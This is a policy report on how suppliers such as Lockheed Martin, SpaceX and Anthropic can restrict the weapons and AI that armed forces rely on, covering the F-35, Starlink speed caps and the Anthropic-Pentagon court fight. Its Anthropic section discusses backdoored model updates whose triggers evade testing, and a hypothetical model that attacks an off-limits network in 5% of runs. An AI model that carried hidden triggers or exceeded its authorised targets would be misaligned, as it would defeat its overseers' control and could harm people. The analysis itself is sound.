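Ordinary data errors in the network can also keep a jet from flying. GAO found in 2020 that inaccurate data in ALIS could lead squadrons to ground flight-ready aircraft, as ExecutiveGov's *GAO* reported. A squadron is right not to fly such an aircraft in peacetime, but a government fighting for its survival could order its engineers to release it.

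ALIS and ODIN matter more for how well the jet fights. According to TWZ, squadrons use them to prepare the mission plan and load it onto the aircraft with the mission data file. Without that plan, the pilot has no calculated route past enemy radars. A squadron that had stored recent files locally might manage for a while, but its plans would get worse as its information aged.

### Keys for secure links and satellite navigation

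Military radios encrypt what they send, and only a radio with the right key can read it. Allied forces change their keys on a schedule, so a country that stopped receiving new ones would lose access to the shared data links when its last key expired. Its pilots would then no longer see the tracks that allied aircraft and radar stations send. Governments keep secret how many keys they hold in advance, so outsiders can only guess whether this would take days or months.

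The Global Positioning System, which the US military runs, has an encrypted signal that is harder to fake than the civilian one. Receivers need current keys to use it. Without them, an aircraft can generally fall back on the civilian signal and on inertial navigation, which tracks the aircraft's own movements but becomes less accurate over time. Lacking current keys would not prevent a planned attack on a bridge at a known position. It would be a much greater problem in an attack on a moving target that somebody else has found, because the pilot needs updates on the target's position.

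TWZ says American authorities might also block a cut-off country's access to satellite communications. Private companies own some of those satellites, so a government may have to worry about those companies' decisions as well as those of American authorities.

### Spare parts

A lack of spare parts would probably ground more jets than any software measure. F-35 owners share one global supply of parts and repairs. The United States has full access to it, yet GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) found that US jets could perform at least one of their missions only 44% of the time in fiscal 2025, down from 67% in 2021. They could perform all of their missions 25% of the time. Shortages of parts, slow repairs, corrosion and new aircraft that arrived without usable combat software all contributed.

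A country can't simply buy the parts elsewhere. TWZ reports that many of the electronic boxes are sealed for export-control reasons and have to go back to designated facilities for repair, because nobody in the user's country knows how to open and fix them. The Aviationist's *Dutch Defence Secretary Boldly Claims F-35 Software Could Be ‘Jailbroken’* (2026) explains that European factories assemble some jets and engines but rely on components from across the Atlantic. Mechanics could take parts from grounded aircraft to keep others flying, but only until the same part has failed on most of the fleet.

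Suppose a country has 40 jets that are ready as often as the American ones, so about 18 can fly on a given day, and that this number falls by 15% a month after the supplier cuts off support. The country would still have 18 ready jets in the first month, but about 7 in the seventh and 3 in the twelfth. Over the year it would get nearly half the flying it would have had with full support, more than half of it in the first four months. If a good stock of spares held the decline to 5% a month, 10 jets would still be ready in the twelfth month. The supplier's power therefore depends heavily on the size of the country's stockpile.

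Under a decision the programme made in 2012, the United States owns even stockpiled F-35 parts until somebody installs them in an aircraft. GAO also found that the Pentagon has no complete record of how many parts it has bought or where they all are. A government that had already fallen out with Washington might well use the parts in its warehouses despite the American claim to them.

### What the export terms forbid

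The sealed boxes and the ban on independent testing keep an owner from preparing for a cut-off while relations are still good, though they don't reduce what a squadron can do today. A country that may not open a component never learns to repair it, and it has little reason to write software changes that it may not test. The Aviationist warns that an owner could lose access to later upgrades and mission data if it made unauthorised changes anyway.

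Companies hold some of this control. TWZ notes that Lockheed Martin and the engine maker, Pratt & Whitney, kept important rights to the technical data and can therefore limit the maintenance that others do. This affects the American services as well as allies, and even the US Air Force can't fully maintain its jets on its own. GAO has complained about the problem since 2014, and found in 2025 that US maintainers could not repair significant corrosion without contractors' help because they lacked the data.

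In 2019 the United States, with the support of other partners, expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme, mainly because Turkey had bought Russian S-400 air-defence missiles. Turkey could not take delivery of F-35s and parts that it had paid for, and Turkish companies lost their place in the supply chain. The case shows that Washington will use its power against an ally and that refusing delivery takes effect immediately. Because Turkey never had an F-35 squadron at home, the case does not show how quickly an operating fleet would deteriorate after being cut off.

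### Testing the kill-switch allegation

The allegation that the F-35 has a remote kill switch spread through European newspapers in March 2025, shortly after the United States suspended military aid and intelligence for Ukraine. General Frederik Vansina, Belgium's chief of defence, replied that "we have no indication that this is possible" and said that the F-35 is not a remote-controlled aircraft. Switzerland's defence department said that nobody could block the jets by interfering with their electronics from outside, and that Switzerland needed no consent to use its weapons in its own defence.

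In an email responding to the rumours, Lockheed Martin referred journalists to these two statements. When TWZ asked the F-35 programme office how the United States could disconnect a user, the office replied that "well-established agreements" gave all operators what they needed, and that it remained committed to providing "full functionality and support".

These replies are weak technical evidence. Vansina spoke only of what Belgium knew. The Swiss department issued a flat denial but did not explain how it had checked. Lockheed Martin, which knows the code, cited two customers who, as far as anyone knows, have never seen it. The programme office answered a question about disconnection by promising not to do it.

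The F-35's other owners could not easily find out for themselves whether its software contains a hidden function. They don't have the full source code and are not allowed to test independently outside the United States. Even the Pentagon's testers carried out only three of nine planned cybersecurity tests in fiscal 2025, using aircraft that will never fly again, and they found further weaknesses. Such tests could miss a deliberately hidden function.

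There are better reasons to doubt the allegation. American forces fly over 800 F-35s themselves, and an enemy who discovered a switch in the exported version would immediately look for it in the American one. Proof of a switch would also ruin the market for American weapons. TWZ found no evidence of one in any country's jets, and in 2023 the US military lost track of an F-35B that flew on after its pilot ejected. In the Royal United Services Institute's *US Weapons and European Capability Gaps*, Justin Bronk, an airpower specialist at the London institute, says outright that no kill switch exists. He adds that this is only partly reassuring, because cutting off parts, software, mission data and maintenance could eventually make a whole fleet unusable.

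Withholding support would disable an ally's F-35s over a long war, so many analysts say the United States has no need of a kill switch. But if Washington learned that an ally planned to bomb a nuclear plant within hours, withholding spare parts would not stop the attack, while a kill switch could. The United States therefore has a motive to build one, and the case against its existence rests on the risks of building it and the lack of any sign of it. A kill switch probably doesn't exist, but no foreign owner can be certain.

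TWZ has raised the possibility that someone could sabotage a squadron through the F-35's logistics network, using ALIS or ODIN to feed it bad data or disrupt its operations. TWZ doubts that this is feasible. If the United States did it to an ally, it would breach its contracts and might endanger other F-35s. Several countries have built firewalls to protect their own data in the network.

### "Jailbreaking" an F-35

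In February 2026 Gijs Tuinman, the Dutch state secretary for defence, offered a different reassurance. Asked on Dutch radio what would happen if American support ended, he said that "just like your iPhone, you can jailbreak an F-35", and refused to explain. Jailbreaking a phone means removing the manufacturer's restrictions so that it can run unapproved software. According to the translation in TWZ's *F-35 software could be jailbreaked like an iPhone*, Tuinman was talking about owners who still wanted to upgrade their jets after a cut-off, not saying that pilots would need a hack to take off.

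No outsider has been able to verify the claim. The Netherlands is not known to have had direct access to the source code. Britain, where BAE Systems wrote parts of the code, and Israel come closest to having such access, and the United States reportedly offered Japan some in 2019. The Aviationist's *No, You Can’t Just ‘Jailbreak’ the F-35* (2026) lists cryptography among the strict limits on what an owner could change. Secure computers commonly accept new software only if it carries a digital signature, a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Anyone without the key has to find a flaw in the signature check or replace the part that performs it.

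Even if Dutch engineers opened the F-35's software, they would still have to change millions of lines of code they did not write, without the design documents, and test the result on aircraft with pilots in them. The most useful gain would be the ability to load their own mission data, but for that they would need good intelligence on enemy radars and a laboratory to check the files. Tuinman may be right that the software can be opened, but a jailbroken jet would still need the same spare parts as any other F-35, such as fuel pumps, and the supply of those parts would limit how long the jets could fly.

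### Israel's exception

Israel is the only country that has negotiated exemptions from many of these limits. According to TWZ, Israel is allowed to operate its version, the F-35I Adir, outside the ALIS and ODIN network, install Israeli software and carry out the heaviest maintenance itself. The Israeli Air Force also has a specially equipped test aircraft, the only one of its kind.

Israel needed American consent for this, which other close allies did not get. It could make use of that consent because it has its own companies to write the software and its own engineers to overhaul the aircraft. A country with thirty jets and no electronics industry would gain little from the same contract.

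Israel is only a partial exception. It still gets its spare parts from abroad, though it seems to have some extra access to them. It also apparently uses the American laboratories as well as its own software, since the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing lists Israel among the countries it supports with mission data work. Israel would thus have more time than other owners and could adapt its jets during a war without asking the United States, but in a long war without American parts its fleet would shrink too.

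The shared supply system also makes it hard for smaller suppliers to restrain Israel. Factories in several countries send F-35 parts to a common pool, which supplies users as they need them. The Aviationist notes that some governments have resisted campaigns to stop supplying Israel, arguing that the programme gives them no way to cut off one user. A country that makes one component can withdraw from the pool, which would hurt every user, including itself, while the United States can remove a single customer.

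### Two weapons supplied to Ukraine

HIMARS is a truck-mounted American rocket launcher. In December 2022 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing US officials, that the United States had secretly altered the launchers it sent to Ukraine so they could not fire the long-range ATACMS missile. The launcher's ordinary rockets reach about 80 kilometres, and ATACMS reaches roughly 300. Washington wanted to lower the risk that Ukraine would strike deep inside Russia and widen the war.

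The second case involves F-16 fighters that European countries gave to Ukraine. In 2024, American specialists reprogrammed the radar-jamming equipment these jets can carry so that it would work against Russian radars. Forbes reported in March 2025, while American aid was suspended, that the United States had stopped this support. Wolfgang Ischinger, a former head of the Munich Security Conference, accepted the restriction as fact. According to The Aviationist, he told the German newspaper Bild that Germany might consider cancelling its F-35 contract if Washington did the same to German F-35s.

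| | HIMARS launchers | F-16 jamming equipment |
|---|---|---|
| What the supplier did | Reportedly altered the launcher before delivery | Reportedly stopped updating the data after delivery |
| When it took effect | With the first attempt to fire the missile | As Russian radars changed |
| What Ukraine could still do | Fire shorter-range rockets at targets of its choice | Fly and attack, at growing risk to the pilot |
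| How the supplier could reverse it | Undo the alteration | Resume the updates |

The altered launcher comes close to a code lock, because it prevents a specific kind of attack however determined the crew is. The Americans set this range limit months in advance, and it did not determine which targets were struck within that range. Ukraine began firing ATACMS in October 2023, after the United States decided to supply them, so the Americans could presumably lift the restriction when their policy changed.

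The jamming case is closer to what F-35 owners face. The equipment kept whatever data it had, and would have become less useful only as the Russians altered their radars. The United States announced on 11 March that it would resume aid, so any halt was probably too short to do much damage. But European governments had supplied the jets, so a country can depend on the United States even for an aircraft that another country supplied.

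In 2022, Washington reportedly built a secret restriction into the HIMARS launchers it gave to a friendly country. This weakens the argument that the F-35 has no kill switch because Washington would never secretly restrict a friend's weapons. But the HIMARS restriction was set before delivery and needed no radio receiver, which an enemy could attack. A hidden block on releasing a certain weapon would therefore be a more plausible fear for F-35 owners than a switch that let Washington disable the aircraft in flight.

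### Which wars an American cut-off could stop

Bronk argues that Europeans worry too much about the F-35 compared with their other military dependence on the United States. In a war with Russia, most NATO members would rely on American forces to destroy Russian air defences, run the command networks and resupply munitions. If the United States stayed out of the war and also actively tried to keep an ally from defending itself, that ally would have more serious problems than its fighter fleet.

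This argument is convincing for the war with Russia that Bronk has in mind. It is less convincing for a war that an F-35 owner starts against a weaker neighbour, in which it might need no American troops or satellites. There, control over the supply of parts and data could be Washington's strongest leverage. It would work mostly as a deterrent, because a government that expected to lose most of its fleet within a year would think harder about starting a war that might last that long. A government planning one night of raids would have much less to fear until afterwards, when it might need its jets for defence.

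Buyers who dislike this cannot quickly replace the F-35. Bronk estimated that Britain would need a decade and vast investment to build a credible force without it. Canada has been reviewing its order, but the alternative under discussion, the Swedish Gripen, would fit badly with the American systems Canada shares for defending the continent, according to TGRT Haber's *F-35 kullanacak müttefik ülkeler tedirgin*. A cut-off would also harm the United States. Greg Bagwell, a former Royal Air Force commander, points out that BAE Systems earned 42% of its revenue there in 2023, and American programmes depend on such foreign companies. NATO's air defences would also be weaker and more reliant on American help, a reliance that successive US administrations have tried to reduce.

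The supplier does not control what a pilot does in flight. It provides parts, files and keys weeks or months beforehand, and nobody in Florida or Texas approves individual attacks. If a pilot bombed something without orders, his own military police could arrest him on landing, before anyone in Washington had begun to discuss withholding spare parts.

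## Starlink and Anthropic: companies that can restrict what armed forces depend on

The F-35's suppliers do most of their work weeks before a flight, but some Ukrainian drones depend on SpaceX, an American company, throughout the flight because the pilot's commands travel over its Starlink internet satellites. In October 2026 Ukrainian crews discovered overnight that the connection failed when a drone flew faster than about 100 miles (161 kilometres) an hour.

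Anthropic, an American AI company, has a different kind of influence over its military customer. Its model, Claude, is a large language model, software that learns from huge amounts of text to answer questions and carry out tasks. The US military runs copies of Claude on its own systems, and Anthropic says it cannot access them. The Pentagon still declared the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic refused to permit two uses of the model.

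### How a satellite operator limits its service

A Starlink terminal is a flat antenna that exchanges data with satellites. Mounted on a drone, it lets the crew control the drone far beyond the roughly 15 kilometres that the radios of small front-line drones can reach. Defence24's *Starlink limit hits Ukraine’s drones. The battlefield depends on SpaceX* warns against thinking of Starlink mainly as a navigation system. A drone that loses the link may still track its position and keep flying, but its crew can no longer see through its camera, steer it onto a moving truck or call it back.

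The operator can refuse service in a region, to a particular terminal, or to any terminal that moves too fast. A regional limit is simple, but it applies equally to a Ukrainian terminal and a Russian one in the next trench. A list of approved terminals can separate the two, as long as somebody keeps it current and removes captured terminals. A speed limit affects many terminals in flight but not one sitting beside a soldier's dugout. Together, these limits can come close to a rule such as "no fast strike drones over this province" without requiring the operator to know what a drone is carrying.

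Ukraine uses both Starlink, the commercial service, and Starshield, a military-grade version that SpaceX provides under US government contracts, according to Mint's *How Starlink limits force Ukraine to fight with the brakes on*, a Wall Street Journal report. Neither works over Russian territory. A spaceflight analyst quoted in The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* (2026) says that drones crossing the border switch to other links, including mobile networks reached with Russian SIM cards.

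### Crimea and Kherson in 2022

People still argue about two decisions on Starlink coverage from the first year of the full-scale war. The facts of the one near Crimea are now fairly clear. Ukraine wanted to attack the Russian fleet at Sevastopol with sea drones, but Starlink did not cover the area, and SpaceX's head, Elon Musk, refused a request to extend coverage there. He said afterwards that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war.

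Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk had given a different account, in which Musk secretly ordered engineers to turn off coverage within 100 kilometres of the Crimean coast. Musk replied that there had been no coverage to turn off, and Isaacson corrected himself. The Ukrainians had wrongly believed that the service reached Crimea. The attack lacked a link in both accounts, but planners who know about a gap in advance can choose another link or target, which a crew cannot do after losing its link halfway through an attack.

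Reuters reported in July 2025, citing three people familiar with the order, that Musk told a SpaceX engineer in late September 2022 to cut coverage in areas that included part of the Kherson region, where Ukrainian troops were on the offensive. At least a hundred terminals reportedly lost service. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. If Reuters is right, this was more serious than the refusal over Crimea, because soldiers were already relying on the service in battle.

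SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, confirmed in February 2023 that the company had limited Ukraine's use of Starlink to control drones. "There are things that we can do, and have done," she told journalists, according to Reuters quotations in *SpaceX limits military use of Starlink for Ukraine*, an article by the Russian state outlet RT. She did not name the measures and said she couldn't say whether they explained the outages of late 2022, so her statement does not establish what happened at Kherson.

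### Keeping Russian drones off the network

In February 2026 SpaceX used the same kind of control in Ukraine's favour, cutting off Russia's access to Starlink after Ukraine found Russian forces mounting terminals on attack drones. According to TechRadar's *Ukraine launches even more Starlink drones despite a 100mph limit* (2026), SpaceX introduced a list of approved terminals and made terminals in Ukraine restart if they exceeded 90 kilometres an hour for two minutes.

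The two measures make up for each other's weaknesses. Someone could still smuggle an approved terminal to the Russians, but it would be little use on a fast drone. The two-minute allowance leaves a small gap, since a drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour covers 6 kilometres in that time. That might be enough for the last stretch of an attack but not for a long approach.

For Ukraine, this was negative control supplied by an outside company, and it worked because SpaceX and Ukraine wanted the same thing. But it also made the commercial service largely unusable on Ukraine's own fast drones, which became more dependent on Starshield.

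### The speed cap of autumn 2026

On the night of 13–14 October 2026, Starshield terminals began without warning to lose their connection when moving faster than 100 miles an hour. They worked at full speed again from 24 October. By 12 November, President Volodymyr Zelensky was saying the restrictions were back, and later that month Ukrainian officials said they applied only over Russian-occupied territory.

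Troops with stationary terminals barely noticed the speed cap. It mostly affected the drones that Ukraine sends 50 to 200 kilometres behind the front to hit supply lines. Stefan Korshak, a Kyiv Post correspondent, reported that Ukraine had sometimes launched more than 50 of these in a day over the summer, and his Ukrainian sources said that Russian fuel deliveries by road had fallen by 60%. The drones fly at roughly twice the cap. Slowing from 320 to 160 kilometres an hour lengthens a 150-kilometre flight from 28 minutes to 56, which gives Russian air defenders twice as long to shoot at them.

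Interceptor drones also became much less useful. Ukrainian sources said interceptors needed terminals that worked at 450 kilometres an hour or more to counter Russia's jet-powered attack drones. In September, before the cap, Ukraine's air force said it stopped over 90% of propeller-driven drones but only about 60% of jet-powered ones. The cap therefore hurt Ukraine where its defence was already weakest, though no published figures isolate the effect.

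Crews also found the service unpredictable. A Ukrainian corps reported that the connection could drop for 10 to 20 seconds at only 110 to 120 kilometres an hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX limits Starlink service for Ukraine’s high-speed military drones without prior warning*. A drone travels 300 to 670 metres in that time with nobody steering it. One pilot told the Wall Street Journal that this meant "more work for the same result", because it took more drones to hit each target.

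### Who ordered the cap?

SpaceX told Ukraine's defence ministry that it was not imposing restrictions and blamed a technical issue. That is hard to believe, because many units reported the same threshold, and a fault would be unlikely to disappear for more than two weeks and then return only on the Russian side of the front line. Some of the irregular drops at lower speeds may well have been technical faults.

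Accounts of who gave the order conflict. Musk wrote that the US government owns and controls Starshield, and that the military and ultimately the president set any limits. The Wall Street Journal reported that Musk ordered the slowdown after talking to President Donald Trump and others in his administration, and that Trump later asked him to restore the service. Reuters, citing two US officials and one Western official, reported that the October order came from the White House. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called that false and said the decision was Musk's under a private contract. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said the Pentagon had issued no directives. Trump told reporters that he was not responsible and did not think Musk was either.

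The motive is uncertain too. The cap came while Washington was pressing Ukraine to stop bombing Russian oil refineries, and many Ukrainians connected the two. Defence24 cautions that this connection is only suspected, though it treats the power to change battlefield terminals remotely as established.

This power is closer to a kill switch than anything that F-35 owners are known to face. It worked remotely and at once, although it disabled only fast-moving terminals. The Americans who reportedly altered Ukraine's HIMARS launchers had to do so before delivery, whereas somebody changed the Starshield speed limit overnight, lifted it ten days later and brought it back in a different form. Once the limit applied only over occupied land, it made one group of targets harder to reach. That restricted Ukraine's choices more than a uniform limit would have, even though no one at SpaceX or in Washington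 had to choose a target for Ukraine. Zelensky complained that the new limit amounted to "partially recognizing" the occupied territories as not Ukrainian.

Ukraine has no full replacement for Starlink. According to Mint, Russian jammers can disrupt mobile networks more easily than Starlink, relay drones are expensive and often delay the video, and HiSKY, an Israeli satellite service that also works inside Russia, needs specialists present during the mission. Changing a drone's link often means sending the drone back to the factory. One company has designed a strike drone with a top speed of 140 kilometres an hour, just under the speed cap. Another option is software that makes the drone less dependent on the link, so an outside restriction on the link can push an armed force towards weapons that people supervise less.

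### The two uses that Anthropic refused

SpaceX can enforce its terms by changing a setting. Anthropic's restrictions on the US military existed only in a contract, according to Judge Rita Lin's account of the facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The company could not enforce them technically or see how the military used its model.

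American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The company let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. Its terms had always prohibited using it for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans.

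In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI allows surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On weapons, he argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for the job, given the harm a mistake might do. If the models became good enough, the objection on weapons would lapse, but the one on surveillance would get stronger.

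At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act, under which the government could compel it to supply the model without restrictions. Amodei refused. On the 27th Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with the company.

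According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell had said that month that the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance, which he called illegal, or in "autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement". The two sides were therefore arguing less about whether to use Claude for these purposes that year than about who could rule them out. The Pentagon can rewrite its own policy on autonomous weapons, but it would have needed Anthropic's agreement to change the contract.

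### Models that exceed their instructions

Lin listed among the undisputed facts in her court that a model such as Claude can give responses that diverge from the goals of the people who trained it, and that the risk is greater when it acts with little or no human supervision. These facts support Amodei's doubts about reliability. A model might, for example, exceed its instructions. In a hypothetical test, a model told to attack one simulated computer network also attacks a network that the testers had placed off limits in 5 runs out of 100.

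That would not mean a drone running the same model would attack the wrong target 5% of the time, because the test's rate would depend on how the testers built the scenario, and the model in the test could choose among many actions. The software that steers a missile can do little except follow an object and hit it. It tends to fail by mistaking one object for another, which a cyber test does not measure.

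Such a result would be a stronger warning about a general-purpose model that plans missions or assigns drones to targets. The limits on its task might be written as a sentence in an order, and the model might have access to many systems it could use to break those limits.

### Could Anthropic alter or disable Claude in use?

The Pentagon's case against Anthropic changed over time. In a memo of 2 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with the company, wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". On 17 March he told the court that it was "reasonably likely" to do something like this. A week later he wrote only about the risk from new versions. Government lawyers then said that access to a model in use was not the department's "true concern", and that the threat was "model poisoning", meaning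 that Anthropic might deliver an update with hidden harmful behaviour.

Anthropic's evidence on the original claim went unanswered. The company hands over a finished model and cannot then access it, change it, shut it down or read what users type. A deployed model does not change by itself. To update it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which cloud companies and the Pentagon test before anyone uses it in operations. A copy of Claude on a military server would keep working if Anthropic closed, but Starshield would not work for long without SpaceX.

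Poisoned updates are harder to rule out, because nobody can inspect a model and list everything it will do. Suppose a hidden flaw makes a model fail on 1 realistic request in 100,000. Testers who try 10,000 such requests have about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If the military then makes a million such requests a day, about ten will fail. A saboteur could improve on this by choosing a trigger that is common in a particular war but almost never comes up in tests.

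The same calculation applies to every company's model, and to unintended flaws. Lin relied on a similar point, that many suppliers could hide something harmful in an update and Anthropic differed only in having questioned the Pentagon and criticised it in public. She found no basis for inferring that a company which objected openly would turn to secret sabotage. A saboteur would also have had good reason to accept the Pentagon's terms and keep quiet.

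The government's better argument is that, even without a saboteur, Anthropic could train its restrictions into the model, so that Claude refuses a task in the middle of an operation. This happened on a small scale in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In a weapon, a trained refusal would act like a code lock for which the commander has no code. However, ordinary refusals are much easier to find than hidden triggers, because testers can ask the model to do the task and reject the model if it refuses.

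### Two courts, two laws

The Pentagon had used two different laws against Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. Judge Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March, but the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit declined to do the same on 8 April. The United States was fighting Iran at the time, and according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the appeals judges weighed financial harm to one company against having courts manage how the military obtains AI during a war.

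The final rulings also went in opposite directions. On 27 August, Lin found for Anthropic on most of its claims. On 25 September, the appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the laws define the risk differently.

| | California, 27 August | Washington, D.C., 25 September |
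|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Whose conduct counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is hostile intent necessary? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation stands |

Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, relied on the argument about training. He found that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The Pentagon could therefore reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" would "fail to engage", which is a concern about positive control. Under that law, it didn't matter whether the company intended harm.

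Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had written the law to address threats such as foreign sabotage, and that it did not cover an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a law firm that advises contractors, asks in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) whether a logistics company would become a supply-chain risk if it refused to send staff into a war zone without enough protection. That is a fair question because the majority read the law so broadly.

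Both rulings can be right on the law, since they concern different laws. The findings about motive are harder to reconcile, because the judges drew them from largely the same events. Lin gave weight to the timing, since the Pentagon had recorded no supply-chain concern about Anthropic during years of cooperation and Hegseth ordered the designation a day after Amodei publicly criticised the government's position. The majority in Washington focused on the failed negotiations, which had reached their deadline on the day of Hegseth's order.

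Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Unless the full court intervenes, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. Lin's order still blocks the wider ban on doing business with Anthropic.

### Who should set limits on autonomous weapons?

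The government's supporters say that limits on war should come from people whom voters can remove. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argues in an institute statement that a company may criticise the government or turn down its business. He says it can't expect to embed itself in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". A company also answers to its investors and usually can't see the secret intelligence behind an operation.

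Amodei agreed that the Pentagon makes military decisions. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*, his restrictions concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". The distinction makes sense because a commander who knows that a model is off limits for a class of weapon can use something else, much as a planner can work around a known gap in satellite coverage.

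It is unclear whether an air-defence battery that fires by itself under supervision counts as lethal autonomous warfare, and somebody has to decide. Michael told the court that, in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a restriction. That would be unworkable during a missile attack. Lin replied that this was an offer to relax the contract, and found no evidence that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations. Separately, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection, but the question alone had alarmed officials.

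A company's refusal also has less effect when the customer can go elsewhere. Hegseth could turn to other AI companies, so Anthropic's restrictions could keep Claude out of a weapon without stopping its development. Ukraine had no such alternative to its satellite link, so whoever set the speed cap had far more power over Ukraine than Anthropic had over the Pentagon.

Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, argues that Congress should set the limits in law, so that neither a company nor the president has the final say. He makes this argument in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, a joint commentary with Horowitz. A law would bind every supplier and outlast a change of president or contractor, but Congress works slowly and would also have to define the unclear cases.

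### What the June 2026 memorandum requires

On 5 June 2026, before either court had given its final ruling, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Its assurance clause requires national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system on which American forces depend, or "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies whose conduct is repeatedly inconsistent with the policy, although they may grant waivers of up to a year.

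Technical measures protect a government better than contracts do. A company that runs a model in its own data centre can switch it off whatever it has signed, and the government can only sue or cancel the contract afterwards. The company cannot switch off a copy that runs on a military server. According to Anthropic's evidence, which went unanswered, Claude already met that part of the clause once the military had deployed it.

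It is less clear whether a restriction on use would breach the clause. A contract that forbids autonomous weapons doesn't give a company the capability to prevent them. A refusal trained into the model might give it that capability, though the government arguably approved the refusal by testing and accepting that version. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement lawyer quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, said she was waiting to see how agencies would turn the policy into a contract clause.

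The clause also requires AI systems to be "controllable", which the memorandum defines as being able to monitor a system's operation and results and to "take corrective action as needed". A separate term, steerability, covers shaping a system's behaviour to pursue given objectives. Together the definitions include the three parts of control over a weapon: setting what it does, observing it and correcting it.

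The definition of controllability sets no time limit, though, and doesn't specify who must be able to intervene. Suppose a drone attacks the wrong lorry at 2 a.m., and engineers study the recording and correct the software by noon. They have monitored the outcome and taken corrective action, but nobody could have stopped the attack. A stricter definition would require that someone can intervene before the weapon hits. Many ordinary missiles would also fail that test, so the Pentagon will have to decide which weapons must pass it. The memorandum gave Hegseth 90 days to update the department's directive on autonomous weapons.

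### Removing the outside veto

Armed forces can rely more on weapons that no supplier can stop. Ukrainian crews with working drones and valid orders cancelled missions because of a setting they did not control and nobody would admit to changing. An enemy can also use a supplier's off switch by stealing access to it or pressuring the company. If the government makes every decision, investigators also have fewer people to question when something goes wrong.

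A government that suppliers cannot refuse loses a check on itself. A supplier's refusal is one of the few obstacles that still work when everyone in the chain of command agrees on a bad order. This check is haphazard because it depends on the views of whoever runs the company, and it can stop a justified attack as easily as an unjustified one. Musk's refusal over Crimea may have prevented an escalation, or it may have saved warships that went on to fire missiles at Ukrainian cities. People who welcome a company's veto in the Starlink case may well object to it in the Anthropic case, and vice versa.

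Denying suppliers access can also slow the response to faults, whatever the suppliers' politics. If Anthropic or another developer discovered that a model in military use sometimes gave the wrong coordinates for a target, a company with access could disable it within minutes. One without access would have to warn the Pentagon and hope that the right official acted. The memorandum allows a company to make changes with government approval, so the government could set up a fast procedure for emergencies. But the threat to cancel contracts might discourage companies from raising doubts. In Lin's case, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the punishment of Anthropic could chill professional debate about the technology's risks.

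The government would have to replace the supplier's judgement with its own testing. The memorandum calls for standard methods and a test range. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's first AI centre, told Breaking Defense that "speed without proper test and evaluation is a catastrophe waiting to happen". Testers can measure how often a model picks the wrong lorry, but they have no authority to decide what error rate is acceptable or whether software should choose targets at all.

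## Aircraft that flew on after losing their operators

Ukrainian crews lost their satellite links in October 2026 because someone had changed a setting. Command links can also fail when an antenna breaks, a hill blocks the signal, an enemy jams it or a friendly crew transmits on the same frequency. The drone keeps flying, perhaps carrying missiles, but nobody can steer it. Where it goes depends on its lost-link behaviour, the routine programmed for this case.

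### From a lost signal to the end of the flight

A command link consists of an uplink, which carries commands to the aircraft, and a return link, which brings back video and flight data. Either can fail without the other. In May 2009 a Predator, the Reaper's smaller predecessor, lost its return link on a mission for the war in Afghanistan, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* (2009). The aircraft did not return to base, and nobody found a crash site.

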